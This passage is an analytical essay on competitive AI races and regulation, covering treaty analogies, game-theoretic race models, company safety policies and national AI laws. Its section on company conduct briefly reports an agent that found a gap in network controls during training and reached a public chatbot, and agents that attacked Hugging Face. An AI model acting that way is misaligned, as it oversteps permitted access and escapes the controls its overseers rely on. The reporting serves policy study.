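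The limits on CFCs were also unusually cheap. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that they would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, largely by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even without any other country taking part, the benefits would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States therefore had good reason to limit CFCs alone, as Tegmark thinks it has to limit uncontrollable AI. But chemists could measure the damage to the ozone layer, and companies could develop substitutes for CFCs. Nobody has comparable figures for AI, and a country that gives up a lead in AI has no substitute for that lead.

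### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it does not provide for inspections. A member that suspected another of violating the treaty could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons program. Much of the work took place in a network called Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the program only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected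 in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

The United States had given up its germ weapons in 1969, before the treaty. Ken Alibek, another senior scientist who left for the West, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their program. Inspections might have corrected that belief. Without them, the Soviets could hide their program, and the Americans had no way to prove they had ended theirs. Two governments that agreed to limit the pace of AI development without inspections could easily suspect each other in the same way.

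The deception did the United States surprisingly little harm, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and had never relied on biological weapons. A country that slowed its AI development for two years while a rival raced ahead in secret might suffer much more. An AI agreement would therefore need better verification than the one on biological weapons. In one respect, verification should be easier for AI, because frontier training still needs enormous data centers, whereas a laboratory can grow anthrax in an ordinary building.

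Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but would expose military and commercial secrets. AI companies guard their models and methods at least as closely, and both Washington and Beijing now use AI in their armed forces. Much of that objection would be removed if inspectors could confirm what a data center was doing without learning how its models work. The equipment they would need is among the least developed parts of verification research.

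## How races between firms and between states affect safety

Supporters of joint limits believe that racing makes AI more dangerous. Researchers cannot test this by rerunning the AI race, so they have mostly built mathematical models of competitors who pursue their own interests. These models can help explain why governments regulate less under pressure, but they cannot show that a government is justified in doing so, because its aims are one of the models' assumptions.

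### Teams that can cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random amount of skill between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

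Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how skilled anyone is, itself included. All *n* teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so it gains ε × *se*/*µ*. But its AI is now more likely to fail if it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams go on trimming until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, at

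*s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least as large as *en*.

When enmity between teams (*e*) and the importance of skill (*µ*) both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If enmity falls by half, two teams take full precautions, but five still run a 60 percent risk. A larger *µ* also makes the race safer, because cutting corners helps a team less when skill matters more.

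Information can make a race more dangerous, though this effect is harder to guess. If all the teams know one another's skill, the most skilled team always wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead over the second team allows. Two evenly matched teams therefore take hardly any. In the two-team example, knowing one another's skill raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

This result does not necessarily count against inspections, because teams in the model choose their level of safety once and cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to judge how hard to race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. In that model, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Openness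 is therefore more promising when competitors can react to what they learn, for example under an agreement to slow down together.

### More firms, or richer ones

AI companies also have to divide limited money, staff and chips between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modeled that choice for firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, working on speed improves a firm's chance of being first, while working on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe.

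When more than a certain number of firms are racing to build AGI, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda of the University of Chicago explained to her school's news service, UChicago Harris (2026), that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could be why some company leaders warn about AI while spending billions to build it.

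The model also complicates the idea of slowing AI by restricting computing power. In the model, extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but if there are only a few firms, the firms may spend enough of those resources on safety to make AGI less dangerous.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same economists, reaches a different result about the number of competitors. In its model, players compete through an activity that threatens them all if it passes some unknown threshold. Adding a second competitor creates the danger, but further competitors make everyone less reckless. Armstrong and colleagues also found one case in which extra teams make the race safer. If each team knows only its own skill, and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. These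 results make it hard to recommend mergers as a general safety policy, but the case for having rules does not depend on which number of firms is safest.

### States that can wait

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states whose knowledge grows by chance over time. In every period, each state can use the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Using the powerful version improves a state's odds of winning but raises the chance of a disaster that would hurt both states. Both would rather lose than suffer the disaster.

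Much of the danger in this model comes from the state that is behind. If its enmity toward the leader is strong and its technology is good enough to give it a chance of winning, it gambles on technology it barely understands. The leader may then hurry too, to finish before its rival causes a disaster. In this case the world becomes safer if the laggard catches up, because a state that is level can win without gambling. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, the laggard waits, and the danger grows as it catches up.

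This differs from the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which evenly matched teams are the most dangerous, partly because they have no option to wait for a safer design. A plan to keep China behind the United States therefore has an uncertain effect on safety. Beijing might stop competing for a particular technology if the American lead is large, but it might gamble if the lead is smaller. The leader could also offer a trade. *The IAEA Solution*, a related model, describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

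Stafford and his colleagues also found that making a technology safer can backfire. In one example with fairly low enmity, both states use their most powerful version whenever its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Just above that level, the laggard holds back. A safety improvement that cut the risk of each use from 18 to 16 percent could raise the total risk, because the laggard would start using the technology. Large enough improvements make everyone safer. Reducing enmity is more reliable, since in this model it never increases the risk.

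### A race between two states in numbers

An invented example shows how the size of a possible disaster affects a state's reasons to race or regulate. Two states compete for a prize worth 10 points, and each can either regulate AI or race. If they make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. A state that races alone has a 70 percent chance. Racing makes a disaster more likely, and each state loses *D* points if one happens.

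| What the states do | Chance of disaster | Result if *D* = 20 | Result if *D* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both regulate | 1% | 4.8 each | 4 each |
| One races | 5% | Racer 6, regulator 2 | Racer 2, regulator −2 |
| Both race | 10% | 3 each | −5 each |

Each result is the average gain from the prize minus the average loss from a disaster. For a state that races alone when *D* is 20, the result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 6.

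When *D* is 20, racing is better for each state whatever its rival does. It brings 6 points instead of 4.8 if the rival regulates, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and get 3 points each, although each would get 4.8 if both regulated.

When *D* is 100, a government does better by regulating, whatever its rival does. It gains 4 points instead of 2 if the rival regulates, and loses 2 instead of 5 if the rival races. It therefore has no reason to wait for the rival to act.

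Whatever its rival does, a state does better by racing when *D* is below 40 and by regulating when *D* is above 50. Between those values, it does better by racing if its rival regulates and by regulating if its rival races.

A milder disaster can leave both states worse off. If *D* falls from 100 to 39, both switch from regulating to racing. The chance of a disaster then rises from 1 to 10 percent, and each state's result falls from 4 points to 1.1. Stafford and his colleagues found the same effect with safer technology.

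The burden a rule imposes matters as much as the size of the disaster. Suppose the rule is so light that a state racing alone has only a 52 percent chance of winning. With *D* at 20, racing alone now brings 4.2 points, less than the 4.8 from regulating together. If the other state races, racing still brings 3 points, but regulating brings 3.8. Regulating is now the better choice whatever the other state does, although the disaster is no worse than before. A state that would race to avoid a strict speed limit could still have good reason to adopt a disclosure law, even if the other state did not.

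A government must also decide which losses to count in *D*. If it owes protection to all its people, it has to count everything they would lose. A leader who thinks mainly about national power may set *D* much lower and race even though the duty to protect people calls for restraint. The example would then explain the leader's choice but not justify it.

Some writers reject the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. The prisoner's dilemma table leaves out that effect because each state chooses once and cannot react to the other. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, which is sensible because the result depends heavily on them.

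In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms react to risk and to each other. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and both firms face a possible disaster whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the risk is low and hold back, without any government telling them to, if it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

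### How people behave and what experts expect

There is much less evidence from real people. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up 338 participants for a simple race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

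The researchers predicted that players would choose safety more often when the risk of a setback could reach 90 percent than when it could reach 60 percent. They found no such difference, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices either. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and that those who were behind took more risks than those who were ahead.

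The reaction to an opponent's choice appeared consistently, but the effect of being behind was weaker and statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Both patterns were found by searching the data after the original predictions had failed, so another experiment should test them. In this experiment, the setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Still, the results give some support to the idea that one competitor's carelessness encourages another's.

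Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 AI specialists in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their estimates. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5. Competition between AI developers or states tied for the highest score, 3.49, with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

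On average, the experts estimated a 16.6 percent chance that competition would lead to a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, if governments and companies made no extra effort. With practical, cost-effective safety measures, the estimate fell to about 7 percent. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by a smaller proportion, from 21.5 to about 12 percent.

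These figures summarize opinions, and experts had to imagine what the safety measures would be. Competition was not among the five risks experts most often named as a top concern. But the estimates suggest that experts think governments and companies could greatly reduce the danger from racing. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for AI risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

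### Rivalry between firms as a reason for rules

The two states in the table could instead be two companies. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so its own *D* may be small even when the public's is enormous. It may therefore race when its country would be much better off if it didn't. But companies in one country share a government that can make them follow the same rule. If *D* is 20 for each company, such a rule gives each 4.8 points instead of 3 and cuts the public's risk of disaster from 10 percent to 1 percent.

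Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimated how much a common rule might slow AI development and reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the model, three labs race for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins them all. Each lab gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added danger. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine learning engineering to when it outperforms human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months when the labs race and 69 months under a common limit on the share of computing power that goes to capabilities research. The extra time lets safety researchers learn more, and the modeled chance of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to about 4 percent.

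Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without limiting speed, lowers the risk only to about 54 percent. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow down less than it does, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. Gan therefore expects the White House accord, which sets no speed limit, to do little to slow the race.

The starting figures of 18 months and 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as illustrations. The comparison between one lab's restraint and a common rule is more useful than the exact percentages. A common rule would also have to bind every serious competitor. If Chinese labs were close behind, an American law could make the United States the lone regulator in the table.

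The pace of a race also depends on how much a lab can gain by getting ahead. Gan found that if every lab immediately published what it learned about improving its models, the labs would slow to the same pace as under the common rule, because none could get ahead. Real companies keep some research secret and publish the rest late, and whatever they publish also helps foreign rivals.

A company can have selfish reasons to want rules that also protect the public. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support regulation because it relieves the pressure on them to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and supported four California bills, including one on safeguards against AI-enabled biological threats.

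### What companies have promised and done

Companies have made some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the safeguards the company requires for models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI may lower these requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

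The clause applies the argument from replacement to a single company's safeguards. Its conditions prevent OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than its rival's, but OpenAI could still weaken them a lot if that rival is very careless. Likewise, in Polborn's model, the most reckless competitor alone determines how much recklessness the race can sustain.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to train models beyond certain levels of capability unless it already had adequate safeguards. The revised policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would determine the pace of development. It still promised to delay development if it judged that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe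 was significant.

That month, Amodei said on a podcast that Anthropic was "under an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). The two policies are good evidence that competition has weakened what companies are willing to promise.

The companies' actions later that year were more encouraging. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the company had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. OpenAI had found early signs that its Astra model could carry out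 exceptionally dangerous cyberattacks, and it wanted stronger evidence that such models would behave as intended.

OpenAI reported that these precautions brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm, the company now expected them to pause the work.

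OpenAI paused work again in September. It had set up an agent to search a stored copy of the web during training, but on September 20 the agent found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Work resumed on October 1, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026). Later in October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

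eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, had disclosed cases in which their models gained access to real organizations during tests.

Outsiders also had some influence over OpenAI's release dates. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of the company, cites court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Kolter said the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay model releases.

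These episodes are strong evidence against the claim that competition prevents a leading company from stopping at all. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work for days or weeks while its competitors were free to continue. But it did so after accidents had exposed specific, repairable faults that threatened its own systems and reputation as well as the public. An eleven-day pause is about 2 percent of the 18-month race in Gan's model, whereas the common rule adds more than four years. OpenAI's pauses are therefore weak evidence that a company would slow down for a year on its own, the kind of restraint for which AI employees sought government help in July.

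## Whether governments have weakened their AI rules under competition

AI companies have loosened some of their safety promises because of competition. It is easier to find out whether governments have, rightly or wrongly, weakened their laws for the same reason, because laws have dates and politicians usually explain them in public.

### What happened to labor and environmental rules

Researchers have looked for races to the bottom in other fields for decades. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Ronald Davies and Krishna Vadlamannati, 2013) compared well over 100 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that a country tended to lower its labor standards when competing countries lowered theirs. Governments did this mainly by enforcing their labor laws less, rather than by rewriting them. A government could weaken AI rules in the same way, for instance by giving its regulator too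 few staff.

The evidence on pollution is more encouraging. David Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how strictly American states enforced federal environmental laws. States followed the states they competed with for investment toward both stricter and laxer enforcement. Katharina Holzinger and colleagues (2008), in *Environmental Policy Convergence*, found that the policies of 24 industrialized countries became much more alike between 1970 and 2000. They attributed this to international agreements and the exchange of ideas, and found no sign that competition for business contributed.

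Strict rules can also spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). Congress had let California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers needed to keep selling in such a large market, so they learned to build cleaner cars, and in 1990 Congress tightened the national limits to match California's.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, described the European version in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). A jurisdiction can spread its rules if it has a large market, the expertise to regulate and the will to be strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily leave, such as consumers, and it must be cheaper for companies to make one product for the whole world than a separate version for that market.

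AI fits Bradford's last condition only partly. Training a frontier model costs so much that a company would rather build one than two, and a model tested for release in Europe has already been tested when it is released in Brazil. But a company can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did so in 2024 with a model that could process images, complaining that European regulation was unpredictable.

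### Two predictions about AI

Smuha (2021), in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, applied these ideas to AI before any large jurisdiction had passed a general AI law. In theory, competition produces good rules if governments can compare laws and change policy quickly, companies can move at low cost, and each country bears the harm its rules allow. Smuha doubted that AI met these conditions. Data centers and skilled workers are expensive to move, laws are hard to compare, and a country may care little about an AI system that harms only foreigners, such as a tool for interfering in their elections.

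Smuha thought the feared race to the bottom had not fully materialized. She expected some governments to compete by regulating first. If a country with a large market adopts safety rules, foreign companies that sell there must comply, while their rivals at home that do not export avoid the expense. The exporters then have a reason to ask their own government for similar rules. The first country's companies benefit because they have already adapted. Smuha's main example was the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which many other countries have imitated. She also warned that countries with different values might converge on the weakest safeguards they could all accept.

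Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2025), in *AI regulation*, put more weight on strategy. If countries' rules differ, companies can practice regulatory arbitrage by moving an activity to wherever the rules suit them best. But they also face many incompatible obligations, so both companies and governments have to trade one problem against the other. Lancieri and colleagues expected countries with similar interests to form clubs with common rules, and the high stakes to push other countries apart. They also expected companies to try to capture the process.

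### Washington

In its July 2024 platform, the Republican Party promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump repealed the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Biden had used emergency powers to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, so the repeal removed a binding duty. On the day of the repeal, DeepSeek released the Chinese model that alarmed Washington, too late to have influenced a promise made six months earlier.

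Republicans in Congress next tried to stop the states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would hold American companies back in competition with China. Many Republican governors objected, and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and musicians' voices. On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to revive it in the annual defense bill failed that December.

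Trump then acted alone. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy". To win, he wrote, American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". He also complained that state laws formed a patchwork hard on start-ups, required "ideological bias" in AI models, and sometimes regulated business beyond the state's borders.

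The order could not cancel any state law, because only Congress or a court can do that. Instead, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. He told the commerce secretary to list the most onerous laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a national law that would preempt conflicting state laws, but not otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI.

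Trump's choice of targets suggests that the race was not his only motive. The one example he named was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which mainly concerns companies that use AI to make decisions about people, such as whom to hire or lend to. Such a law has little effect on who builds the most capable model. He exempted rules protecting children from chatbots, though these could burden a leading AI company more.

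In 2026 federal policy began to move the other way, although without binding rules. In a June 2 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump told security agencies to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Developers of the most capable models could then voluntarily give the government access to them for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Trump specified that nothing in that part of the order authorized mandatory licensing or approval before release.

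An earlier draft had set 90 days of access, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The final order is therefore weaker than its draft but still adds oversight to the 2025 policy. The signing was postponed from May, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump defended the limited regulation by saying the United States leads in AI partly "because we refuse to stifle this innovation". He justified the new testing by citing the security problems that advanced models create.

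The public has had little chance to judge the voluntary testing framework. Officials finished it in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). A draft order to create a self-regulatory body for frontier AI companies circulated inside the administration and then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. When the White House presented its industry accord on September 29, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

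Bills in Congress have changed more than the administration's position has. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years without creating national safety rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a national framework that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group still thought it did too little about advanced AI. By September, Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, again in exchange for overriding state laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

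Supporters of preemption thus came to offer much more regulation in return, even though competition with China had not eased. But these offers were only drafts, and according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), at the end of September the most Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections was a weak measure on electricity costs.

### The states

California is the best place to look for a race to the bottom because so many AI companies could leave it. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

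Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in the state, but his main stated objection was that the bill singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them for anything risky. Competition for companies may well have influenced him, but the veto message alone is not enough to establish how much.

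A year later Newsom signed a lighter law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and it protects employees who report dangers. It does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state laws. The version the legislature passed in June would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Hochul and legislative leaders agreed to replace much of it with California's approach and to cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much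 shorter deadline than California's.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It adds a yearly independent audit to the requirement for a safety plan, according to *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (ABC7 Chicago, 2026). Pritzker said Congress and the president should have passed something similar, but that many of them were "captive to special interests". *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) described the law as part of an effort to build a national framework out of state laws.

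Contrary to what a race to the bottom would predict, California, New York and Illinois followed one another into regulation, even after the federal government had threatened their funding. However, California and New York both gave up stricter bills and settled for laws that rely on disclosure, which places little burden on developers. New York weakened its rules in some respects to bring them closer to California's, while Illinois went further than California.

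Colorado's legislature passed a law on algorithmic discrimination in 2024, but in August 2025 it postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. Technology companies had complained about the expense, and Governor Jared Polis had worried about the effect on innovation since signing the law.

### The European Union's delay

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most ambitious AI law in force. It bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments known as the digital omnibus. The European Parliament approved the final text in June 2026, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' approval on June 29.

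| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| At least one supervised testing scheme in each country | August 2, 2026 | August 2, 2027 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
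| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | No change |

The official explanation is that the EU was not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, lists missing technical standards and unfinished national oversight among the problems. A company that follows an official EU standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, the maker of a hiring tool has to work out for itself what counts as adequate data or human supervision. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and another in August 2025, and had published only one standard by October 2026.

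EU politicians also talked about competition. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) described the changes as a way to support companies while keeping the law's main provisions. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause to protect Europe's competitiveness. The Commission publicly refused the next day but proposed a delay four months later. By then the standards bodies had missed their second deadline, so the reversal does not prove that the companies persuaded the Commission.

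The pattern of delays fits the official explanation fairly well. The companies had also asked the EU to pause the duties for general-purpose models, but the EU kept those duties, and developers already had a code of practice they could follow for them. The pattern also fits a competitive motive, because pausing the general-purpose duties would mostly have helped American developers, while pausing the high-risk rules helped the many European companies that make or use high-risk systems.

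The omnibus loosened some parts of the law and tightened others. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes simpler obligations for smaller organizations and new restrictions on sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented and on AI-generated images of child abuse. Raposo (2026), who thinks the AI Act overregulates, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that the EU had only given itself more time. The omnibus was therefore less of a retreat than its language of "burden reduction" implies. Even so, someone rejected by a faulty hiring tool in early 2027 will lack protections the original law would have given them.

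In February 2025 the European Commission also announced that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case in court, because it saw no prospect of agreement. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the EU was cutting back its digital rules to make Europe more competitive, and denied that it was yielding to American pressure. The withdrawal is better evidence of competition's influence than the delay to the high-risk rules, because missing standards cannot explain it.

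### Britain and Asia

The British government has postponed an AI law it had promised. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise less firmly. In February 2025 *The Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly because they feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. That June the government put it off for at least another year because it wanted a broader bill that would also deal with a dispute over copyright.

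In September 2026 a UK parliamentary committee called for an AI bill. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, and he hopes to negotiate them through the G20. If Britain waits for other countries to agree before passing a bill, those countries will have some control over when British people get protection.

China softened its draft rules on generative AI before issuing them in July 2023, then added other rules later. The final measures dropped the draft's licensing requirement. The draft would also have made providers ensure that their training data was truthful and retrain a model within three months if it produced forbidden content. The final measures called for effective steps to improve the data, removed the three-month deadline, and exempted systems not offered to the public. Chinese developers were trying to catch up with ChatGPT at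 the time, which fits the view that competition influenced the changes.

China kept adding AI rules afterward. Providers must assess the safety of services that could influence public opinion and file those services with the authorities, who had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. Under a 2024 technical standard, a provider tests its model with at least 500 questions that it should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry labels, some visible and some hidden in the file.

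Much of this regulation serves political censorship, so it is weak evidence of how China would treat a costly rule to prevent loss of control over AI. In 2025 China's legislature dropped a comprehensive AI law from its plan for the year. But China has shown that a government can impose approval procedures on a strategic industry and still have companies close to the frontier.

South Korea and Japan chose gentler laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 with duties for high-impact AI, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, about $20,000. Japan's 2025 law has no penalties for companies. The Japanese government appealed openly to competition, aiming to make the country the world's friendliest place for AI development.

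### What voters say they want

Polls show little public support for governments putting the AI race ahead of rules. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, surveyed more than 3,000 adults in the United States. Eighty percent said the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9 percent said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Majorities of both parties preferred the rules.

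But 79 percent in the same survey thought it important that the United States have more advanced AI than other countries. Many people evidently want both a lead and safety rules, as Cantwell did in the Senate. The question about speed did not mention China, so respondents did not have to choose between a safety rule and staying ahead of a rival.

In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 58 percent of Americans worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 percent worried more that it would go too far. The question mentioned no drawbacks of regulation, which makes regulation easier to favor. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 72 percent of people would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62 percent about two years earlier. However, people can feel reassured by a law without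 caring enough about it to let it affect their vote.

These answers, along with the October 2026 poll in which far more Americans thought AI was developing too fast than too slowly, support the political duty to regulate. They are less useful for choosing particular rules, since hardly any respondent would know the difference between an incident report and a licensing system.

### Competition as a cause and as an explanation

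Politicians in Washington, Brussels and Tokyo have all cited competition when defending lighter or delayed rules, but it is much harder to show that competition changed their decisions.

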